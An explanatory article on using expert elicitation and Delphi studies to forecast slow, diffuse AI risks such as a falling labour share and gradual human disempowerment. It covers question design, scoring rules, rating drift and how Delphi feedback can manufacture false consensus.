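# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies on slow, diffuse AI risks

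## What is expert elicitation, and what makes an AI risk diffuse?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgments, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Engineers, health agencies and climate scientists have used it for decades, and researchers now use it to ask about artificial intelligence. Some of their questions concern sudden events, such as an attack or an accident. Others concern diffuse risks, which are harms that build up over years and across many places, with no single moment at which they happen. Examples include a falling share of income going to workers, weaker public institutions, and a growing habit of leaving decisions to machines.

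### A change without a date

The fall in the share of income that goes to workers is an example of the kind of change that people fear AI will prolong or speed up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The Bureau's series begins in 1947 and covers the US nonfarm business sector, roughly three quarters of the economy. The share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026. Most of that fall came before today's AI systems existed, so it is not evidence that AI shrinks workers' share.

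Even a trained observer could tell that the decline in labor's share of output was lasting, and not a dip, only years after it had begun. When the share dropped in the early 1980s, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2024) decided to wait a few years, and it partly recovered. It fell and recovered again in the early 1990s. When it fell once more in the early 2000s, the economist waited again, but this time it stayed down, at around 57 percent compared with 64 percent earlier.

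The reported record low keeps changing. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the lowest share since 1947, at 53.8 percent. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the lowest level in the series, also 53.8 percent, for the following quarter. May's record low was higher, at 54.1 percent, because the Bureau had revised the January figure, as its staff explained for Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a new low of 52.9 percent in August and revised it to 52.8 percent in September. November's 53.0 percent is a record low only because the Bureau has since raised the September figure. In FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an index in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's public database, the second quarter is now above the third, which implies a second-quarter share of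 about 53.4 percent.

The size of the decline in the US labour share also depends on how statisticians classify income. An Uber driver's earnings, for example, are partly pay for driving and partly a return on owning the car, and a statistician has to decide how to split them. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) builds six versions of the labour share that make such choices differently. Between 1946 and 2022, the version that excludes housing fell by about 4.5 percentage points, while the version that credits the self-employed with an employee's wage fell by about 9.3. Across the six, the typical pace of decline rose from 0.3 points per decade before 1970 to 1.1 between 1970 and 1995 and 2.2 after 1995. We can use these data to estimate the level of the labour share and how fast it is falling, but there is no single day on which American workers lost their share. For the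 same reason, a forecaster who is asked when the next stretch of the decline will happen has no date to give.

### Asking experts before the evidence is in

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defines the method as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often as probability distributions. He is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has questioned specialists on climate change and on the cost of small nuclear reactors. He warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, and reserves it for decisions that must be made before the research can finish. Officials who judge whether a new treatment is worth its cost face such decisions. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* notes that the missing evidence may never become available, and that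 they may not be legally allowed to wait for it.

Expert elicitation has long been used to inform decisions about risk. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list its use in nuclear safety, for the European Union and the US nuclear regulator in the 1990s; in food-borne disease, for the World Health Organization; in predicting the behaviour of ice sheets; and in the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where it supported decisions from 1995 to 2018.

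A good elicitation is more like a patient interview than a poll. In Morgan's teaching example, he asks a colleague for the longest a drive to the airport could take in normal traffic. The colleague says 45 minutes, but when asked whether it has ever taken longer, remembers that it once took an hour, so the maximum goes up to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks for the minimum, and after that for probabilities at particular points, such as the chance of arriving in under 60 minutes (98 percent). He asks for the best estimate last because people who begin with one tend to stay too close to it. Experts can be interviewed one at a time, as Morgan does, or take part in a Delphi study, where they answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own.

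AI's slow effects fit the conditions for expert elicitation well. Researchers cannot observe the same country both with and without AI, and figures on pay, trust or the quality of government arrive late and need revision. Meanwhile, governments have to set taxes, fund training and write rules.

### Gradual disempowerment

A lower labour share might be unwelcome without being a disaster, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a series of such changes could end in one. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest of the explanation is that these systems depend on people, which is harder to notice because it has always been true. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers. States need taxpayers, as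 well as soldiers and officials who are able to refuse an order. Customs and ideas need human minds to carry them, so a custom that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them.

If AI systems take over the work, the thinking and the enforcing, institutions will depend less on people and face less pressure to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent. These states need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Profits from AI could have a similar effect.

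The argument does not require a hostile machine or a sudden leap in capability. Companies that keep people in charge of every purchase fall behind those that don't. Governments adopt AI because rival governments have. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to take, which makes it more likely that machines will take it. Each system also struggles to correct failures in the others. For example, if a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

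Kulveit and colleagues separate two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their part in economic and political decisions dwindles, so the usual economic figures still look healthy. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, and extinction becomes possible. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on theory and historical comparison, and they give no probability or timetable. One of their supporting facts is also disputed. They describe labour's share of US income as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, while Karabarbounis documents a long decline. This does limited damage to their argument, which requires only that economies still depend heavily on human work. But it shows that well-informed people can disagree about whether even one of the best-measured quantities in the subject is changing.

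A drift of this kind may still end in a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Only the critical event would have a specific date, because the weakening would be gradual.

The obvious objection, raised in the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would notice these problems and respond as they emerge. The post also says that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were aligned, meaning that it wanted what people want. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the objection in sociological terms. He argues that every feedback loop in the scenarios he examines makes matters worse, whereas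 real societies also push back. They interpret what is happening to them, organise, fight over it and sometimes change course.

Jedlička has a point about the scenarios, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures spill over. They argue that voters might use the state to protect jobs, but firms that gain from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to sway both the state and public opinion, and those who resist will lose out to those who do not. The dispute depends on whether correction is faster than erosion, and neither side indicates how fast either would be. It is somewhat discouraging that it took years to become confident that the early 2000s drop in the labour share would last. But this is weak evidence, because nobody was treating the drop as an emergency.

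### Reading a panel's numbers

Studies of these questions report a few standard statistics. In an invented example, five economists each forecast the US labour share in 2035, in percent, by giving three numbers called quantile forecasts. The 10th percentile forecast is the value that the economist thinks the outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below. The 50th and 90th percentile forecasts are defined the same way, with 50 and 90 percent chances.

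| Economist | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| C | 48 | 51 | 53 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| E | 47 | 54 | 58 |

The central forecasts in the middle column, in order, are 44, 49, 51, 52 and 54, so the median is the middle one, 51. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. With five answers, it runs from the second to the fourth, here 49 to 52. If economist A had said 24 instead of 44, neither statistic would change, but the average would drop from 50 to 46. Researchers like the median because it resists outliers, but for the same reason a summary can leave out a lone pessimist with a good argument.

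The same thing happens in real data, such as Karabarbounis's estimates of how far the labour share had fallen since 1970 in 16 countries. The median fall was 8.6 points, with an interquartile range of 5 to 13.4, but the simple average was 12.9 because the share fell much further in a few countries.

The outer columns show how unsure each expert is, measured by the distance from that person's 10th to 90th percentile. The interquartile range instead describes how far the experts differ from one another. Economist D is quite sure (50 to 54) and E much less so (47 to 58). A's 90th percentile is 50, so A sees less than one chance in ten of reaching the panel's median of 51. Taking the median of each column produces a panel forecast of 47, 51 and 53, which matches none of the five experts' forecasts. Morgan prefers to show the spread of individual judgments because, when experts hold very different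 models of the world, the combined distribution may not represent anybody's view.

The ranges people give also tend to be too narrow. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value about 2 percent of the time. He calls the overconfidence "ubiquitous".

### Three difficulties

Diffuse risks have no clear outcome against which to score a forecast. The labour share is a favourable case, but even there a forecast that matched the figure published in September could be wrong by November, once the figure for that quarter had been revised. For human influence over culture or the state, there is hardly anything to check. Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of it, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but concede that external reference points are mostly missing. They also quote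 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who in 2024 put at 50 percent the chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Extinction would be easy to recognise, but two honest judges could date the ceding of control ten years apart, or disagree about whether it had begun. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. A forecast can equally prevent what it predicts, so a warning that frightens a parliament into averting the harm will look mistaken afterwards.

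No single discipline covers the question. Even for one economic indicator, the falling labour share, Karabarbounis finds the causes hard to separate. He sorts them into technology, product markets, labour markets, capital markets and globalisation, and says that his own preference for technological causes is not necessarily the dominant view among economists. Kulveit and colleagues list economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory as relevant to the whole process, and an expert in one of these is a layperson in most of the others. Morgan raises the more serious doubt that knowing a great deal about a subject does not always help a person predict it. He thinks this doubt should grow as questions move away from well-tested models towards outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave, as diffuse AI risks heavily do.

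How a question is asked affects the answer. When members of a committee that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency attached numbers to the word "likely", the lowest probability they would accept for it varied by a factor of about ten thousand, which is one reason to ask for numbers instead of words. Asking for numbers introduces anchoring, in which a figure people have already seen influences their later judgments. A panel shown the 1950s labour share beside the question may well answer differently from one shown last year's. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the participants argued that the procedure could have influenced the results and that some of them might have misread the questions. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence".

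## What can experts be asked when no dated event settles the answer?

Surveys about the future of AI usually ask when something will happen. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers such questions since 2016. Its results show how much predicted dates can change with a question's wording, even when the event looks sharply defined.

### The trouble with dates

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked random subsets when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 answered), or every occupation (774 answered). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

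These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

Every edition has shown a gap of this kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, put the automation of all occupations 122 years away. AI Impacts ran the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied. A Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

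| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list some possible causes. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's job may well make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. That confusion would be serious for diffuse risks, because machines reduce workers' income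 only if someone uses them.

A second wording effect is easier to isolate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives sample wordings for a fixed-year question (how likely is it that such machines exist in 10 years?) and a fixed-probability question (how many years from now will they exist with 10 percent probability?). Both trace the same curve of probability over time. But when Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one type of question, machines that can do every task reached a 50 percent chance of existing in 34 years for the fixed-year group and 17 years for the fixed-probability group. They gave the two results equal weight when combining them because they couldn't tell which was more accurate.

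Each respondent gave three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve through them. The average of all the curves reaches 50 percent in 2047, which is not the year the middle researcher named. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The change between editions is probably more informative than any single date, because the wording stayed nearly the same while the forecast dates moved earlier.

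### Forms of question

Questions about diffuse risks can't rely on a dated event. If somebody already measures the thing that might change, the simplest alternative is to ask experts for quantile forecasts of its level at set dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of specialists in computing, economics, industry and policy that the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. One question was, roughly, what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18 percent, and the 25th percentile forecast was 9 percent.

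The usual problem with such questions is the starting figure. Panelists were shown a baseline of 2 percent, taken from an early version of a study whose later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The panel's answer of 18 percent is nine times the 2 percent baseline but only a little more than four times the later midpoint. Nobody knows what the panel would have answered if it had seen 4.1 percent.

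Quantile questions have a good scoring rule, but it works only if an outcome eventually arrives. The penalty grows with the distance between forecast and outcome, at a rate that depends on which is higher. For a forecast *x* of the quantile *q* and an outcome *y*, the penalty is *q*(*y* − *x*) if the outcome is higher and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if it is lower. For example, if the 25th percentile forecast is 9, an outcome of 13 gives a penalty of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and an outcome of 5 gives a penalty of 0.75 × 4 = 3. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantiles they believe.

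Experts can be asked about a rate of change, such as the percentage change in the number of US blue-collar jobs between January 2025 and January 2031. Unlike a level, a rate is unaffected by a revision that shifts the whole series proportionally. But respondents easily confuse the units. If the US labour share starts at 53 percent and falls by two percentage points over a decade, it ends at 51 percent. If it falls by 2 percent a year, it ends near 43 percent. The panel's question on jobs had a different problem. It correctly gave the past growth of blue-collar employment as 2.67 percent, but the table above that figure mistakenly repeated the white-collar total for 2024. A panelist who calculated growth from the totals in the table would have got about 11 percent.

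Threshold questions ask for the probability that a quantity passes a stated line. They are attractive because the answer is a single number that a minister can remember, but that number depends on which line is chosen. In the invented panel of the previous section, economist D's 10th percentile for the labour share in 2035 was 50 and the central forecast was 52. D should therefore give a 10 percent chance of a share below 50 and a 50 percent chance of a share below 52, even though both answers come from the same view of the future.

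Experts can also be asked when a threshold will be crossed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May the organisation responsible for the benchmark added a new model to the benchmark, so early and late respondents may have worked from different evidence.

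To ask how large an effect will be, researchers can describe several classes of effect and have experts divide 100 percent among them. Murphy and colleagues used the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is an event like the rise of humans. Experts put 32 percent on level 9 or above by 2040. The Institute will never score this question because it considers the answer inherently subjective. The scale also measures only the size of an impact, so someone who expects a golden age and someone who expects ruin could both put 100 percent on level 10. A question about harm needs classes of harm, like those on the severity scale in the MIT-led study of 272 experts.

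Some qualities have no unit, so experts can only rate them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines sensitivity as the extent to which a hazard would harm a given group if it materialised. A definition like this helps, but two respondents can still disagree about where "high" begins. The advisers who attached very different numbers to the word "likely" had the same problem, and solving it takes a more elaborate method than the other forms of question need.

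### From a worry to a question

The fear that governments will come to depend on machine decisions is too vague for an expert to put a number on. It could mean that officials use AI to draft letters, that they follow its advice without thinking, or that they could no longer manage without it.

The first step is to choose a place where the worry would show up, for instance disability benefits. Next comes a quantity that somebody could count, such as the percentage of claims that the agency decides without any official reading the file. The question then needs dates, a data source and a rule for what happens if the source disappears. For several of their questions, Murphy and colleagues name a fallback of at least three outside experts. An invented but complete question might read:

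> In what percentage of the national agency's first decisions on disability-benefit claims in 2031 will no official have read the claimant's file beforehand? The answer will come from the national audit office's yearly check of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions. If the office no longer runs the check, three independent specialists will estimate the figure. The figure was 4 percent in 2026. Please give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts.

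The answers then need checking. Suppose one expert types 20, 12 and 30. The 10th percentile is above the 50th, which is impossible because an outcome can't be less likely to fall below 20 than below 12. Forecasters call this quantile crossing. Software could sort the numbers, but that would raise the expert's central forecast from 12 to 20 without the expert's knowledge, so it is safer to send the answer back. An expert who types 30, 12 and 5 has probably read the 10th percentile as the value with a 10 percent chance of being *exceeded*, and can fix that in a few seconds.

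Percentages below 0 or above 100 are impossible too. Other checks compare answers to different questions. If the first question covers claims whose files no official read, and the second covers claims on which an official spent less than ten minutes, the second group includes the first, so every quantile in the second answer must be at least as high as in the first. Answers to the AI Impacts questions on tasks and occupations fail a comparison of this kind. Across dates, the probability that the figure has ever passed 50 percent can't go down. The figure itself can go down, because a parliament may bring the officials back, so a check that required every forecast to rise would assume the trend that the experts are being asked about.

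Testing questions on a few experts first is worth the time. Even after extensive vetting, Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposing ways. The finished question is still only a proxy for the underlying concern. An official may read every file and always agree with the machine, so a careful designer would also ask how often officials overturn its recommendations.

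### Tipping points

Some people worry less about the pace of a change than about a tipping point, beyond which the change continues by itself or becomes hard to reverse. Climate research offers a model for asking experts about tipping points. In a 2009 elicitation by Elmar Kriegler and four colleagues, published in *PNAS*, 43 scientists gave probabilities for major changes in five systems: the Atlantic overturning circulation (which carries heat northwards), the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest, and El Niño (the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific).

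Kriegler and colleagues laid out low, medium and high corridors of future warming and asked experts how likely each change, such as the loss of ice, would be if the temperature stayed within each one. They did not ask when the changes would happen. With these conditional forecasts, an ice specialist doesn't have to guess what governments will do about emissions.

The scientists could also give a probability range instead of a single number. Two people might both put the chance of a collapse around 20 percent, one based on a good model and the other on a guess. With ranges, the first might say 15 to 25 percent and the second 2 to 60. A wide range can still support a decision if its lower end is alarming. The answers in the study showed large uncertainty, but Kriegler and colleagues could still derive cautious lower limits for the chance of at least one of the five changes, 16 percent for warming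 of 2 to 4 °C above the level of 2000 and 56 percent for warming beyond 4 °C.

To ask the same kind of question about a society, a researcher would have to replace nearly every part of the question. Instead of temperature, the researcher would use a measure of how far AI has spread, such as the share of hiring, lending and benefit decisions that machines make. Instead of each climate system, the researcher would choose an institution whose failure can be described, such as a benefits agency that could not return to human decision-making within ten years if parliament ordered it to. An expert could then give the lowest and highest probability of that failure if machines made 30 to 60 percent of the decisions by 2040.

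Experts on AI have less evidence to draw on than scientists who study ice, who have physics and a record of earlier warm periods. Nobody has seen a state in which AI does most of the governing. The corridor is also less independent of the outcome. A weakened agency may well buy more AI because it is weak, whereas a melting ice sheet does not change how much carbon people burn. An elicitation of this kind could still show which institutions experts think would be hardest to restore, but its percentages would deserve much less trust than the climate ones.

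### When the raters change

The most developed method for ratings comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Thousands of experts rate countries, year by year, on questions such as how far the government censors the media, mostly on scales with a few steps. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and country.

Some experts are stricter than others, and V-Dem's statistical model is meant to separate strictness from facts. The model places each country in each year at a position *z* on a line from worse to better. Each expert has a reliability, *β*, and a set of cut-points on the line, *τ*, where one category ends and the next begins. The probability that an expert chooses a given category or a lower one is Φ(*τ* − *βz*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For a country at 0.5, a strict expert with a reliability of 1 and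 a cut-point of 1.0 between "2" and "3" has a 69 percent chance of giving a 2 or less. A lenient expert with the same reliability and a cut-point of 0 has a 31 percent chance. A 2 from the strict expert and a 3 from the lenient one can therefore describe the same country.

V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries, to estimate the cut-points. One might describe a country where the state owns the main television channel and pressures its editors, but newspapers print criticism freely. All raters get the same facts, so any difference between their ratings comes from how they use the scale.

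V-Dem's scores show democracy declining across much of the world over the past decade or so. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that the scores alone can establish this. They collected indicators that need less judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. One possible explanation is that V-Dem's experts have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they keep reading about democratic decline. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for an expert who is always strict. But if every expert's thresholds for each rating rise by the same amount in the same year, the model produces the same ratings as it would if every country had become less democratic.

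Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that the countable indicators cover only a narrow part of democracy, and that choosing and coding them takes judgement too. A leader can fill the courts with allies and frighten the press while still holding elections. They also disputed that expert bias explains the decline. Little and Meng claim only that the evidence for a global fall is weaker than it looks, not that democracy is healthy. Each side's criticisms of the other's data seem right, so the size of the decline remains uncertain.

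The same dispute would probably arise over any yearly rating of human control over institutions, since the raters would be reading many warnings about AI. One safeguard would be to have them also rate the same invented country every year. If its rating fell, the cause would be a change in the raters, since the country's description would be the same.

### Letting a later panel decide

When no measurement will ever settle a question, experts can still forecast what later judges will say, a method called intersubjective resolution. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues described three levels of AI ability for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles about half of freelance software jobs that take eight hours. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can take on most such jobs that take up to five days.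 In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best human minds and workers. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in a December 2030 survey. Murphy and colleagues call the survey result "ground truth" because the votes can be counted.

The average answers were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow. The report's summary first presented these as probabilities, which made it look as if experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance. A member of an online forum objected in November 2025. The summary had treated choosing the best match among three descriptions as saying that the description had come true, which is a stronger claim, and it had treated a share of votes as a probability. The forum writer titotal then explained the second error in full and discussed it with the Institute.

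Panelists with different beliefs can give the same expected share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one panelist sees a 25 percent chance of an advance so striking that 80 percent of the judges choose "rapid", and expects only 4 percent to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4 = 23 percent. Another sees only a 10 percent chance of such an advance but expects one judge in six to choose "rapid" even without one, which also gives 23 percent. A third may be certain that exactly 23 percent of the judges will choose it. The survey collected only the expected shares, so nobody can work back from them to the probabilities.

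The Institute revised the report to state that the average expert believes 23 percent of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Copies with the old wording still circulate. Anyone who wants a probability would do better to ask how likely it is that more judges will choose "rapid" than either alternative.

The early summary also described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, although the scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected a real plateau had no closer option to choose.

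The 2030 judges' standards may also shift, possibly in the opposite direction from V-Dem's, as people get used to abilities that would once have astonished them. To guard against this, Murphy and colleagues tie the scenarios to fixed comparisons. An ability counts only if it costs no more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same working time, and typically only if it is at least as reliable as the people who did the job in 2025. If the panel has changed greatly or no longer exists, they plan to recruit a new one with the original mix of 40 percent computer scientists, 35 percent policy specialists, 15 percent people from industry and 10 percent economists.

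## How does a Delphi study work, and when is its agreement false?

After experts in a Delphi study see a summary of the group's answers, their own answers usually move closer together, and researchers often present that agreement as the main finding. The agreement is informative if the experts learned something from each other, but it is a false consensus if the procedure itself produced it, through its feedback, its wording or the loss of some panelists.

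### Seven experts and an atomic war

RAND, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Its researchers had also studied how to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters, which anyone could check within 24 hours. Answers to the first Delphi question could not be checked this way. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the experiment, which RAND had kept secret for about ten years. The researchers asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner, pick targets in American industry, and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut US arms production to a quarter of its normal level.

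heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes a panel of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a factor of 100, and their last from 167 to 360, a factor of about two. Nobody ever found out whether the final range was closer to the truth.

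Dalkey and Helmer wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of the group. Between questionnaires, they passed on data that one of the experts had requested, such as output figures for steel mills, and considerations that one had raised, such as how far the grid could reroute electricity. They tried not to reveal the estimates of the experts who had raised these points. This information gave the experts reasons to converge. For example, an economist who learned that power could be rerouted had a reason to change an estimate. Later Delphi studies usually send back the group's numbers as well, so panelists can move towards the middle without learning anything about the subject.

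### The procedure

In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Answers are anonymous, the organisers control the feedback over several rounds, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion.

The organisers recruit a panel and write the questions. Each panelist answers alone and, in a well-run study, gives reasons. The answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can back down without embarrassment. A facilitator then summarises the answers, typically with the median, the interquartile range and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The panelists read the summary and answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone outside the interquartile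 range to defend or reconsider their answer.

Inviting outliers to explain their answers can bring out an argument nobody else has thought of. It also gives them extra work, because they have to write a defence every round while panelists near the median can leave the comment box empty. A busy outlier can avoid this work by moving a few points toward the median.

The organisers also need a stopping rule. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when the answers agree closely enough, or stop when the answers no longer change. Definitions of "closely enough" vary a lot. Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that about a quarter of those that set out to measure consensus never defined it. Among those that defined it as a percentage of panelists in agreement, the median threshold was 75 percent. The MIT-led study of 272 experts has its own consensus rule,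 and any such rule is partly arbitrary.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. New AI models may come out in that time, so it can be unclear whether a panelist revised a forecast because of the feedback or because of a new model. Real-time Delphis, which have no rounds, are faster but don't remove this ambiguity.

### How a spread can narrow by itself

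In this invented example, nine experts forecast the percentage of disability-benefit claims that an agency will decide in 2031 without an official reading the file. The facilitator sends back only the median and interquartile range, and each expert then moves their forecast three-fifths of the way towards the median.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
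| First round | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| Second round | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 39 | 47 |

The median is 25 in both rounds, but the interquartile range shrinks from 15–45 to 21–33, or from 30 points wide to 12. If the organisers had defined consensus as a width of 15 points or less, they could now announce consensus, although nobody has offered a new reason or fact. Expert I may have forecast 80 because the agency has already signed a contract to automate its decisions, which the other experts would want to know but never learned.

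Moving towards the median can be sensible. An expert who knows little about benefits agencies may reasonably assume that the other eight know more, and the middle of a group's answers is often better than a typical member's. But the group's first answers should be counted as evidence only once, and a reader who concludes from the narrow second-round range that nine experts are now fairly sure is counting them twice.

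Drop-out can have the same effect. Suppose panelists H and I don't return, and the other seven repeat their first answers. The median falls from 25 to 20 and the interquartile range becomes 12.5–30, although no one has changed their mind. Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that panelists with more extreme views were more likely to leave a Delphi study than those near the group's average. His study was not fully controlled, but organisers can easily check their own data for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

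### Two camps and one median

A panel's answers can also stop changing between rounds while the experts still disagree. Suppose 20 experts rate how badly AI will weaken public institutions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very badly).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Second round | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The median rating is 3 in both rounds, but only two of the 20 experts chose it. The others form two camps, so a reader who sees only the median would miss the split and might infer moderate concern.

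Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook on Delphi, proposed that organisers stop when the distribution of answers is stable, whether or not the panel agrees. To measure stability, organisers add up the changes in each column between rounds, halve the total because each person who moves leaves one column and enters another, and divide by the size of the panel. Scheibe and his colleagues treated anything below 15 percent as stable. Here the changes add up to 2, so the result is 1 out of 20, or 5 percent, and the organisers should stop and report two camps. If they insisted on consensus, they would run more rounds until the dissenters gave in or left.

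If one panelist moves from 2 to 4 while another moves from 4 to 2, the columns stay the same and the measure shows no change. To detect these moves, organisers have to follow each person's answers from round to round.

### Does convergence bring accuracy?

Researchers can test whether a Delphi group's agreement is accurate only with questions that have known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments in which participants, mostly students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. The spread of answers narrows mostly between the first and second rounds, as Dalkey had found the year before.

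More detailed statistics do not seem to help. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, gave two groups 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people their own percentile within the group worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, and more people changed their answers.

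A number alone can change panelists' answers, even when it is false. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer gave panelists a false summary of the group's answers, and the panelists moved towards it. A few years earlier, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant had done something similar in a study of goals for a school of education. The panel first rated one item below average. Cyphert and Gant falsely reported that it had scored highly, and the panel then rated it well above average, though nobody had argued for it.

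The sharpest attack on Delphi came from Sackman (1974), at RAND. *Delphi Assessment* concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal way of generating ideas. In *Delphi Critique*, he attributes its results to "manipulated group suggestion" and adds that laypeople and experts often give indistinguishable answers. Joseph Coates, who worked on technology assessment, replied that Sackman had missed the point, since people use Delphi for judgments that no experiment could settle. Coates is right that even a rigorous questionnaire about 2040 can't be validated today, but that doesn't justify feedback that changes people's answers without informing them.

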